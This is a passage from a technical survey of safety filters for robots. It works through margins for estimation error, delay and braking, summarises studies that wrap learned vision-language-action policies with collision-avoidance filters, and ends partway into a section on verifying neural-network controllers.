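People cause a similar problem. If the safety filter assumes that everyone nearby may move in the worst possible way, the only safe command for a robot in a busy passage may be to stand still. Hsu and colleagues describe methods that "unfreeze" the robot by narrowing the assumed movements to fit what it has observed. If a person has been walking steadily along the passage, for instance, the filter no longer assumes that they might turn and run into the robot. The robot can then move, but it usually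 loses the guarantee of safety for all time unless the designer can justify further assumptions about how people behave.

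## Adding margins for estimation error, delay and braking limits

The safety filters in the previous section used the vehicle's true position and speed, but a real filter has only estimates of them. A proof written for the true state then shows only that the estimated state stays in the safe set, so the vehicle can hit the person even while the estimate is in that set.

Suppose the switching design brakes fully at a reported gap of 3.6 m, and the reported speed of 6 m/s is correct. If the true gap is 3.3 m, the vehicle hits the person at 1.7 m/s. The software calculates h as zero, not negative, until the impact, so the log contains no violation. If, in addition, the true speed is 6.4 m/s and the brakes respond 0.15 seconds late and deliver only 4 m/s², the impact speed is 4.7 m/s.

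### The distance the vehicle really needs

Suppose the estimated position is wrong by at most 0.3 m and the estimated speed by at most 0.4 m/s. The brakes respond 0.15 seconds after the measurement, and slope and worn pads leave a guaranteed braking of 4 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle is 0.3 m closer than reported and moving at 6.4 m/s. It rolls on for 0.15 seconds and then brakes, so it needs

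0.3 + 6.4 × 0.15 + 6.4²/(2 × 4) = 0.3 + 0.96 + 5.12 = 6.38 m

| Assumption | Distance needed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state, no delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 3.60 m | |
| Braking at only 4 m/s² | 4.50 m | 0.90 m |
| True speed up to 0.4 m/s higher | 5.12 m | 0.62 m |
| Delay of 0.15 s | 6.08 m | 0.96 m |
| True gap up to 0.3 m shorter | 6.38 m | 0.30 m |

Adding the margins in a different order would change their shares slightly, because the delay and the weak brakes add more stopping distance at higher speed. At 8 m the vehicle is still safe, but it must now command full braking within about 0.27 seconds instead of 0.73.

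The delay is the full time from the measurement until the brakes apply force, including the wait for the next check. The calculation assumes that the vehicle does not speed up during the delay. If the policy could accelerate the vehicle at 2 m/s² in that time, the required distance would be 6.9 m.

This calculation is easy because the worst state is clearly the closest and fastest one that fits the estimate. A drone among several obstacles has no single worst state, so researchers have developed more general ways of adding a margin.

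### A known error bound

A measurement-robust barrier function assumes a known limit ε on the size of the estimation error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced it for systems that estimate their state from camera images. The ordinary condition h' ≥ −2h may hold at the estimate and fail at the true state, so they require it to hold with something to spare:

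h' + 2h ≥ ε(A + B|u|)

The software evaluates the left side at the estimated state. A is the maximum change, per unit of estimation error, in the part of the left side that doesn't involve the command, and B is the corresponding maximum for the command's effect. If the condition holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition holds at every state within ε of it, including the true state. The term with |u| requires a larger margin for stronger commands because their effect depends on the true state, which is known only to within ε.

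For the vehicle, h is the gap minus v²/8. Errors of 0.3 m in the gap and 0.4 m/s in the speed combine to ε = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. For speeds up to 6.4 m/s, A is about 4.8 and B is 0.25. At a reported speed of 6 m/s, the ordinary condition requires braking once the reported gap falls to 7.5 m, and the robust condition requires it at 8.7 m.

The robust condition can be impossible to meet even in a safe state. Suppose the vehicle has almost stopped at a reported gap of 0.5 m. The true gap is at least 0.2 m, and from 0.4 m/s the vehicle needs only 2 cm to stop. But the left side of the condition is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the right side is at least 2.4, and braking can't make up the difference because it no longer changes h at zero speed. The designer then has to reduce the error or find another h. The 2020 paper also derives the largest error that a given h tolerates in each state, which the designer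 can use to identify where the camera needs the most training images.

Its test used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot that had to keep its tilt within limits. A model trained on 800 images estimated the robot's position and tilt from a virtual camera. The ordinary safety filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust one, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above ε, so the theorem did not strictly apply to that run.

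*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the method on a real Segway. To account for the motors' limits, the software simulated a backup controller one second ahead, much as in model predictive shielding. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from the origin and estimated its position with a camera. Comparing these position estimates with those from a motion-capture system gave an error bound of 0.4 m.

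With the ordinary safety filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, even though its estimated position stayed behind it. With the robust filter, both the actual and estimated positions stayed behind the line. In simulation, with a constant error of 0.4 m, the Segway crossed after 3 seconds under the ordinary filter. The published results show only one trajectory for each controller, so they demonstrate the failure and a fix but don't measure how reliable the fix is. Cosner and colleagues estimated some of the slopes used to calculate A and B by sampling simulated states and taking the steepest slope, but a steeper one could lie between the samples.

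### Errors larger than expected

A measurement-robust barrier function guarantees nothing once the error exceeds ε. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a condition whose guarantee weakens gradually instead:

h' + 2h ≥ γ₁y + γ₂y²

Here y is the amount by which one unit of command changes h', and the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. A wrong estimate does harm by changing the command the controller issues. If the command differs by at most d from the one for the true state, the error in h' is at most d × y. If d is at most γ₁, the first term covers this error and the machine stays in the original safe set. If d is larger, the machine stays in an inflated set, in which h can fall no lower than −(d − γ₁)²/(8γ₂).

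With γ₁ and γ₂ both equal to 1 and a braking command off by 2 m/s², the vehicle can go 12.5 cm past the boundary of its safe set. This overshoot is harmless if the designer drew the boundary half a metre from the person. The designer can build this controller without an error bound, but needs one to know which guarantee applies.

Such a function exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, but only if the actuators have no limits. At the boundary of the vehicle's largest safe set, the ordinary condition requires the full 5 m/s² at a speed of 6 m/s. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, the new condition would require 7.2 m/s², so the designer has to start from a smaller set. Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can also cause problems, because a small error in the estimate then changes the command a great deal.

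Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with errors chosen to make the state look safer than it was. With an error of 0.2, a Segway left the safe set under the ordinary condition but stayed inside it under the new one.

### Margins from the Kalman filter

A fixed bound has to be large enough for the worst conditions, even when the sensors are working well. The covariance of a Kalman filter changes with the conditions, and Vahs and colleagues use it in what they call a belief control barrier function. The function takes the estimated margin and subtracts 2.33 times its standard deviation for a 1 per cent risk, or 1.64 times for 5 per cent.

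After the forklift moved out of the way in the earlier example, the standard deviations were about 0.19 m for the gap and 0.19 m/s for the speed. At 6 m/s with 4 m/s² of braking, a speed error of 0.1 m/s changes the stopping distance by about 0.15 m. If the two errors were independent, keeping the risk to 1 per cent would require a margin of about 0.8 m. But in that example the Kalman filter overestimates the gap whenever it underestimates the speed, so the errors add up and the margin has to be 1.1 m.

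The risk applies to each instant, not to a whole journey. A new reading can also shift the estimate out of the safe set at once. In a one-dimensional example from Vahs and colleagues, the probability of this is up to 9 per cent if the reading arrives when the estimate is at the boundary. They add a further margin to limit that probability.

In 100 simulated runs past an obstacle, the version with the further margin had no collisions, the version without it had one, and two earlier methods had three each. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In a test with a real drone, sensor noise and sampling rate changed along a corridor. The drone had no collisions in any of its 20 flights with the belief function, but the ordinary barrier function did not keep it safe.

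*Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Yaghoubi, Fainekos and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that limits the probability of a collision over a period instead of at each instant. The method divides the permitted risk between the chance that the estimation error exceeds its bound and the chance that a collision happens although the bound holds. In a simulated lane change among 15 other vehicles, the limit was 10 per cent, with 1 per cent allowed for the first event and about 9 per cent left for the second. The calculated risk exceeded the limit at two moments, when no available command could meet it.

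The simulation does not confirm the 10 per cent figure. The proof requires a 99 per cent probability that the error never exceeds 0.5. Yaghoubi and colleagues chose 0.5 because the error was smaller than that in over 99 per cent of the simulated data, which is a weaker condition. Their margin is also too small by their own definition. With a collision radius of 0.25 and an error of 0.5, the estimated positions should stay 0.75 apart, but the value used in the simulation corresponds to a separation of only about 0.56.

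### A bound from calibration runs

The error bound can also come from conformal prediction. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) combines such a bound with a value function computed on a grid, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The method computes the function over estimated states instead of true ones, enlarges every obstacle by the error bound, and treats the effect of errors on the estimator as a disturbance. The function also includes a barrier condition, so a safety filter can use it to limit commands at run time.

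The calibration runs record errors only at the sampling times, and the error can grow in between. If it is at most r at one sample, then after a time τ it is at most

r·e^(Lτ) + (w/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

where L describes how fast an existing error grows and w how fast disturbances and noise add new error. If L is zero, the bound is simply r + wτ.

Jahanshahi and Chen simulate a robot that moves in a plane and has to pass between circular obstacles of radius 2. It measures its position with noise of up to 0.1 along each axis and does not measure its speed. With 500 calibration runs and a permitted failure probability of 5 per cent, r is 0.0742. They report that the robot stayed safe in more than 95 per cent of cases, but they do not say how many runs they tested.

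They set L to zero and w to 0.0146. These values do not satisfy the proof's assumption, because the disturbance alone can change the speed error at a rate of 0.1 along each axis. This makes little difference here, since the samples are 0.02 seconds apart and the error can grow by at most about 0.01 in that time.

The choice of disturbances matters more. The estimator never uses its readings to correct the speed, so the errors from successive pushes add up. In the calibration runs the pushes were random and largely cancelled out. A steady push of 0.1, which the model allows, would make the speed estimate wrong by 0.5 at the end of a five-second run, nearly seven times the calibrated bound. A slope or a constant wind has this effect, so the calibration runs would have to include them.

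### The separation distance for industrial robots

Engineers who install robot arms in factories use a formula much like the 6.38 m calculation. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people, gives the minimum distance at which the robot must begin to stop:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
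- S_s is the distance it covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, a term that COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) takes from another standard, ISO 13855. It allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

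The Robot Report and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, write that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066. However, ISO (2025) describes the new ISO 10218-2 as complementing ISO/TS 15066. An engineer should therefore check the formula and its prescribed values against the 2025 text before using them.

Take an arm moving at 1 m/s, with purely illustrative values. It reacts in 0.15 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, while a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. Let C be 0.2 m, Z_d 0.1 m and Z_r 0.02 m. Then

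S = 0.675 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.02 ≈ 1.3 m

More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement, and less than a tenth from the two uncertainties.

The formula is not meant for the yard vehicle. Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022), which describes a tool for calculating the distance, restricts the tool to industrial robots and excludes mobile platforms. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the 6.38 m leaves out the person's own movement. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers another 2.6 m during the 1.75 seconds the vehicle takes to react and stop. The vehicle would then need 9 m, so at 8 m it would already be too close.

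### When the margin is too large

Margins can keep a machine from doing its job. In a simulation by Nanayakkara and colleagues, a robot had to follow a winding path that partly left a corridor. With γ₁ and γ₂ set to 2 and an error of only 0.1, it stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow the path at all. In a flight test by Vahs and colleagues, a drone stopped in front of an obstacle because the gap on one side was too risky, and took 5 to 10 seconds to move slowly around the other side.

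For the yard vehicle at 6 m/s, driving more slowly helps more than better sensors or a shorter delay. Perfect estimates of position and speed would reduce the 6.38 m by about 1 m, and halving the delay would reduce it by about 0.5 m. Slowing to 5 m/s reduces it by 1.6 m and adds only two seconds to a 60 m trip. The vehicle needs to slow down only where a person might be within range.

Close to an obstacle, the position error matters most and slowing down hardly helps. Even when the vehicle reports a speed of zero, it may be moving at 0.4 m/s, so it needs 0.38 m of clearance: 0.3 m for position error, 0.06 m for delay and 0.02 m for braking. With these sensors, it cannot safely dock within 20 cm of a loading bay at any speed, so that task requires a more accurate sensor for the last metre.

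Better sensing is also the only remedy when the uncertainty keeps growing. In another experiment by Vahs and colleagues, a drone measured its speed but not its position, so its position estimate drifted. A fan blew on it while a pilot tried to steer it out of its permitted region. The safety filter kept it inside by holding it closer and closer to the centre. If such a flight goes on long enough, the margin becomes so large that no position in the region is acceptable. The drone has to land or get a position reading before then.

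Accepting a weaker guarantee usually gains little. In the forklift example, raising the permitted risk from 1 to 5 per cent shortens the margin from 1.1 to about 0.8 m. Saving about 30 cm is a poor reason to accept five times the risk of hitting a person, though that trade may be reasonable if the obstacle is an empty cardboard box.

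## Running a learned policy under a safety filter

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", into motion commands for a robot arm. Most experiments in this section use π0.5, one such policy, trained on human demonstrations. It can complete a task but knock over a glass on the way.

A safety filter can check such a policy's commands, but it needs the position and shape of whatever the arm must not touch, which the policy does not output. Engineers therefore add a perception module that builds a simple geometric shape for each obstacle. The filter then changes any motion proposed by the policy that would bring the arm too close to one of these shapes.

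### From a camera image to a corrected command

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a system of this kind called AEGIS, which works with an existing policy without retraining it. At the start of a task, AEGIS builds the obstacle's shape in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images but does not control the robot, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to be in the way, for example "red milk carton".
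2. A detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into points in space.
3. The software discards points outside the workspace, then the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

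The control barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. To measure it, the software places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and calculates the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If that distance is positive, the plane separates the two. The software keeps turning the plane towards the position where the distance is largest, so that h does not understate the gap.

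Twenty times a second, the safety filter finds the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

h' ≥ −10h

The gripper may approach the obstacle at up to 1 m/s when the gap is 10 cm, and at up to 10 cm/s when the gap is 1 cm. With this factor of 10, the rule for the time between checks requires them to be less than 0.1 seconds apart. AEGIS checks every 0.05 seconds, and the calculation takes about 0.36 ms.

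AEGIS assumes that the gripper reaches the commanded velocity instantly. The gripper then has no stopping distance, so every position without contact counts as safe. This assumption is reasonable for a slow, light arm, but a fast or heavy one needs a braking margin, as the yard vehicle does.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle, provided that the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The third step above makes the second condition harder to meet, because it discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre. On a tall bottle, those points are probably the top and base, so an ellipsoid around the rest may be too small to enclose the bottle.

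### What the safety filter achieved

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to 16 simulated manipulation tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle close to the target object and one with it in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. On its own, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1 per cent of episodes and completed the task in 57.8 per cent. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions in 68.9 per cent and completed the task in 67.5 per cent.

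Task completion improved because the unprotected policy often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm, but they present those results in a video, without counts.

The averages hide large differences between scenarios. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that, with AEGIS, the share of collision-free episodes ranged from 32 to 100 per cent across the eight scenarios in one of the benchmark's four task groups.

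About 31 per cent of all episodes still included a collision, although the theorem rules out gripper collisions if its conditions hold. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception errors, such as naming the wrong object or making the ellipsoid too small. They add that AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

A later experiment suggests that perception is only part of the problem. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, gave a similar gripper-only safety filter the simulator's exact obstacle geometry. Collisions on SafeLIBERO fell from 31.3 to 21.9 per cent, so perfect perception removed less than a third of them. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well reduced collisions to 14.4 per cent.

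The benchmark also defines collisions strictly, counting any episode in which the obstacle moves more than about 1 mm, whether or not the arm touched it.

### Three successors

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so it relies on an outdated position if the obstacle moves. The system in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the positions of all tracked objects at every step. It also identifies the one object the policy is about to approach and treats all the others as obstacles, whereas AEGIS avoids only the one obstacle it identifies.

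The system identifies that object from π0.5's own calculations. Such networks contain many "attention heads", which each assign weights to parts of the image. Park and colleagues found one head whose weights concentrate on the object the arm is heading for. Reading these weights takes 0.8 ms, so the system can do it at every step. A separate vision-language model would be too slow for that. If no object clearly stands out, the system treats everything as an obstacle. Confidently choosing the wrong object is more dangerous, because the system then stops treating that object as an obstacle.

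Park and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with 50 episodes per task. They compared their system with a safety filter that received one obstacle's exact shape and position at the start and never updated them. When obstacles moved, collisions averaged 71 per cent with that filter and 27 per cent with their system. Their system did slightly worse than the filter when obstacles stood still, at 27 per cent compared with 21.

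Agarwal and Raghunathan extend AEGIS by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each of which adds one constraint to the optimisation problem. They also add a tracker that follows points on the obstacle in the camera image and shifts the obstacle's ellipsoid every five steps. The tracker keeps the ellipsoid's original shape and orientation and assumes that the obstacle stays at the same height.

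These changes improve protection, but they break several assumptions of the proof. The barrier condition omits the obstacle's velocity, and the software only approximates how the wrist and forearm move. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the system carries out the policy's original command, even though that command has just failed the check. Park and colleagues' system makes an emergency stop instead. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge these gaps and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

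Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They replace the ellipsoids with a Poisson safety function, which one equation defines for all obstacles together:

∇²h = f, with f negative in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

The solution resembles the steady temperature in a room where the air is heated at every point and the surfaces of obstacles stay at zero degrees. It is positive everywhere in free space and falls smoothly to zero at each surface, whatever the surface's shape.

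The safety filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points spread over the arm. To protect the surface between these points, the software enlarges every obstacle by the point spacing. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around that object too. Without the points around held objects, the share of collision-free episodes in simulation fell from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent.

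Solving the equation on a 1 cm grid over the whole workspace takes about 260 ms per update, too slow for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use a 3 cm grid for the workspace and a 1 cm grid only around the task, which reduces the time to 8.5 ms.

| System | Protects | Simulated test | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | SafeLIBERO, 1,600 episodes | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% | Franka arm, no counts |
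| Park and colleagues | Gripper | SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles, 800 episodes | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% | None |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Six obstacle conditions, five with movement, 624 episodes each | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% | SO-101 arm: contact in 11 of 16 episodes → 3 of 16 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | SafeLIBERO, 1,600 episodes | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% | Franka arm, no rates |

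The arrows show the change from the policy alone to the policy with the safety filter. The rows are not directly comparable because the studies count collisions differently and use different obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues' simulated system also had noiseless perception.

The best evidence therefore comes from studies that ran AEGIS under the same conditions as their own systems. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's test, AEGIS had collisions in 36 per cent of episodes, compared with 27 per cent for their own system. Wilkinson and colleagues measured 27 per cent for AEGIS and 9 per cent for theirs, but the two systems completed the task without a collision about equally often, in 54 per cent of episodes for AEGIS and 52 per cent for theirs. Whole-body protection mostly replaced collisions with unfinished tasks. That is a good exchange if the obstacle may be a person's hand, but it means the robot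 often fails to finish its task.

### Pushed outside the training data

The tasks go unfinished partly because the safety filter moves the robot into situations the policy never saw in training. Suppose every demonstration showed the gripper moving straight to a bowl, and the safety filter lifts it over a bottle. The camera images from that height differ from those in the demonstrations, so the policy's next command may be poor, and each poor command can take the arm further from familiar positions. Hu and colleagues observed that the arm avoided the obstacle and then behaved erratically from unusual heights.

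The policy also returns commands in batches called "chunks", which contain ten commands each in Agarwal and Raghunathan's system. It cannot respond to a correction until it calculates the next chunk. In their test with static obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent.

The safety proof still holds, but it covers only the listed hazards. An arm that behaves erratically may drop what it is holding, which a collision constraint does not prevent.

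In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) try to prepare the policy for these corrections by training it on more varied demonstrations. They used a real Franka arm and two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, both with an obstacle blocking the direct path. They trained each version of the policy on the same number of demonstrations. One set contained only direct paths. Another also included curved paths and paths shifted left or right, without an obstacle in the way. A third also included demonstrations of going over or around an obstacle.

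The table gives the percentage of 20 attempts in which the arm completed the task without a collision. GR00T N1.5 is a second vision-language-action model.

| Demonstrations | Safety filter | π0.5, sponge / drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge / drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths only | No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Direct paths only | Yes | 5 / 5 | 40 / 40 |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65 / 75 | 75 / 70 |
| Avoidance | Yes | 75 / 90 | 75 / 90 |

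The policies trained on direct paths collided every time without the safety filter. None of the 240 filtered attempts in the table ended in a collision, so the choice of demonstrations affected only whether the arm finished its task. Avoidance demonstrations from one task also helped with another. When those from the sponge task made up half of π0.5's training data, its success at closing the drawer rose from 5 to 65 per cent.

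Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states the robot visits under the safety filter, if the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the original ones are. The proof treats the visited states as fixed, but retraining the policy changes which states the robot visits, so the experiments are more convincing than the theorem.

### Braking along the planned path

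A safety filter can avoid unfamiliar positions by changing the arm's speed but not its path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) turn each chunk of commands into a smooth trajectory. The safety filter then checks, up to 1,000 times a second, whether the arm could continue for one more short step and still stop in time along that trajectory.

The check uses reachability analysis to calculate everywhere the arm and any nearby person or object could be until the arm has stopped, given limits on speed, acceleration and measurement error. If these regions do not overlap, the arm continues. Otherwise it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. A second version of the safety filter allows contact when the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. The policy does not receive the arm's speed as an input, so slowing down does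 not by itself produce inputs unlike those in its training data.

Römer and colleagues tested three tasks over 100 runs in simulation, with a ball moving across the table. The unprotected policy succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts on average. A safety filter based on a barrier function reduced this to 4 per cent, and braking along the path reduced it to 69 to 72 per cent, depending on whether light contact was allowed. Braking reduced success more on the hardest task, from 74 to at most 38 per cent. They also report that their method beat reactive safety filters on real hardware, in tasks that included taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork of food into someone's mouth.

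Braking works well around people, who usually move out of the way, but if a box is in the path, the arm will wait in front of it indefinitely. Huang and colleagues' approach suits that case better because it prepares the policy to take a different route. A robot that works among both people and boxes probably needs both methods, so that it can brake immediately and then take a new path if the obstacle doesn't move.

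### Safety filters learned from images

All these systems protect against collisions, which a designer can define with a distance formula. Other harms, such as spilling a cup of coffee, have no such formula, so a latent safety filter learns from images which states are harmful. A neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state. The designer then trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how safe each command is in that state.

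The critic learns an approximate version of the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which gives the smallest margin that will ever occur under the best commands. In steps, and without disturbances, the exact function satisfies

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

where s is the state, a the command, f(s, a) the next state and ℓ(s) the present safety margin, which is negative if harm has occurred. During operation, the safety filter accepts the policy's command if the critic's estimate is above a small threshold. Otherwise it uses a command from a learned backup policy.

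This keeps the structure of a monitor and an intervention, but the classical proof loses most of its premises:

- **The motion model.** The designer no longer has an equation for f, only a learned model or recorded examples. The formula above also has no worst-case disturbance.
- **The state.** An image may not determine what happens next. It might not show how full a cup is, for instance, or the part of the arm that is out of view.
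- **The harmful set.** If a network decides which images show harm, its mistakes change what the safety filter protects against.
- **The solution.** The critic only approximates V, and nobody has checked it in every state.
- **The backup controller.** A learned backup policy, unlike an analysed backup controller, does not ensure that a safe command always exists.

The training method can introduce another error. To make learning stable, designers usually replace V(s) with a weighted average, (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γV(s), where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.95, the present margin ℓ(s) is 1, and the best achievable future value V(s) is −0.05, so harm is unavoidable. The average is 0.05 − 0.0475 = 0.0025, which is positive, so the state appears safe. Requiring a value above a small threshold instead of zero catches this case, but nobody has derived that threshold from a bound on the critic's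 error.

Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar criticism, that a latent safety filter is only as good as its learned model and gives no independent geometric guarantee in situations the model has not seen. The methods above are therefore better for harms with a known geometry. Latent safety filters are worth considering for spills and similar harms, where there may be no other protection.

### Safety rules in plain language

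A latent safety filter normally covers one fixed kind of harm. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* trains a single critic that also receives a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Part of π0.5 combines the rule, the camera images and the arm's joint positions into one latent state.

The tests covered 50 simulated scenes per task. When the arm had to move a block past forbidden objects, the safety filter reduced collisions from 76 to 46 per cent, but task success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 per cent, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62 to 6 per cent. The filter worked better when the arm had to pick up three coloured blocks in the right order, which it did in 80 per cent of scenes with the filter and in none without it.

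Better perception alone would not fix this. When the critic received the exact positions of all objects, collisions in the block-moving task stayed at 46 per cent. The safety filter did respond to the wording of the rule. In separate runs of that task, the arm touched the forbidden object 26 per cent of the time and an object the rule did not mention 74 per cent of the time. With objects that had not appeared in training, contact with the forbidden object rose to 52 per cent.

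Training the critic requires labels for which states break the rule. The experiments used exact distances from the simulator, which are not available for a real spill, so the paper tested whether eleven vision-language models could judge failure from images. Each model saw 500 images, and in half of them the robot had disturbed a forbidden object.

The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right in 75.8 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. It recognised 95.2 per cent of the safe images but only 56.4 per cent of the failures. GPT-5.5 came second overall and recognised 52.8 per cent of the failures. Five models found fewer than 10 per cent of the failures because they labelled nearly every image safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B found the most failures, 85.6 per cent, but also labelled 64 per cent of the safe images as failures.

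The test may account for part of the difficulty, because an object counted as disturbed if it had moved from its original place, and a single image may not show that. Even so, a judge that misses over 40 per cent of failures can't define the harmful set for a safety filter. Its false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent would also be a problem at run time, since at ten images a second it means about one false alarm every two seconds.

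### Training the constraint into the policy

*CBF-RL* (2025) goes further and removes the safety filter after training. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error, to train a humanoid robot to climb stairs. During training, the filter uses a control barrier function to correct unsafe commands, and the policy also receives a reward for safe behaviour.

This has advantages for a humanoid. The policy experiences the corrections while it is still learning, so it is less likely to reach unfamiliar states later. A sudden override could also make a walking robot fall. *CBF-RL* cites the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every control step.

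That computing time seems a weak reason, at least for robot arms. Agarwal and Raghunathan's safety filter, with five ellipsoids, took about 2.2 ms or less in 99 per cent of steps on a laptop processor, while each call to the policy took 177 ms. A humanoid has more joints and harder dynamics, but 2.2 ms is well below the 20 ms that China's new standard allows for a whole-body calculation.

The main argument against removing the safety filter is that the system loses its safety proof. The filter's barrier condition limits every command, whatever the policy proposes. A reward only makes safe commands more likely, and the policy may still choose an unsafe one in a state that training did not cover. Without the filter, a new hazard also requires retraining, whereas the filter only needs the new obstacle's shape.

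Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from running their trained π0.5 policies on the sponge task with the safety filter off. The policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80 per cent of attempts with familiar obstacles and 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones. For the policy trained on avoidance, the figures were 65 and 35 per cent. With the filter on, both policies avoided every collision. Both had learned by imitation rather than with a barrier function, so a policy trained with *CBF-RL* might do better without the filter.

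For most robots, it is better to train the policy with the constraint and keep the safety filter too. The policy should then need fewer corrections, and the designer can use a log of the remaining ones to find where training fell short. Removing the safety filter makes sense mainly where an override would itself be dangerous, as it might be for a humanoid halfway up a staircase. The designer then has to show that the policy's own commands are safe in every state the robot may encounter.

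## Verifying a neural network inside the control loop

An engineer can try to prove before deployment that the network and the machine together stay in the safe set, rather than override the network's commands at run time. This suits a robot for which an override is itself dangerous, such as the humanoid halfway up a staircase. But the proof has to cover every state the robot may start in, and so far such proofs work only for small networks.

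Engineers use two main procedures. Closed-loop reachability follows a whole region of states through the loop, one step at a time. Certificate learning trains a Lyapunov or barrier function together with the controller and then checks the function over the whole region.

### One step by hand

Suppose a network with two neurons brakes the yard vehicle, using the exact gap g and speed v:

n₁ = ReLU(2v − g + 1)
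n₂ = ReLU(2v − g − 4)
u = n₁ − n₂

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. When n₁ exceeds 5, n₂ subtracts the excess, so the braking u never exceeds 5 m/s². On a level road, a vehicle that starts 8 m from the person at 6 m/s slows smoothly and settles 1 m away.

An engineer wants to prove that a vehicle that receives a new command every 0.1 seconds stays safe starting from any gap between 7.9 and 8.1 m and any speed between 5.9 and 6.1 m/s. These ranges form a box with its centre at (8, 6) and a radius of 0.1 in each direction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give the standard rule for passing a box through a layer of neurons. The centre goes through the layer's formula as usual, and each radius is multiplied by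 the absolute value of its weight.

Here the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the input to n₁ is 5 ± 0.3 and the input to n₂ is 0 ± 0.3. After the ReLU, n₁ lies between 4.7 and 5.3, and n₂ between 0 and 0.3. The braking lies between 4.7 − 0.3 = 4.4 and 5.3 − 0 = 5.3 m/s².

The network's true output lies between 4.7 and 5. The calculation gives a range three times as wide because it combines the largest n₁ with the smallest n₂, although the two always rise and fall together.

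The next speed is v − 0.1u, which gives a range from 5.9 − 0.53 = 5.37 to 6.1 − 0.44 = 5.66 m/s. This adds another error, because it pairs the fastest vehicle with the weakest braking, while the real network brakes harder at higher speeds. The result is the starting box for the next step, so the errors compound:

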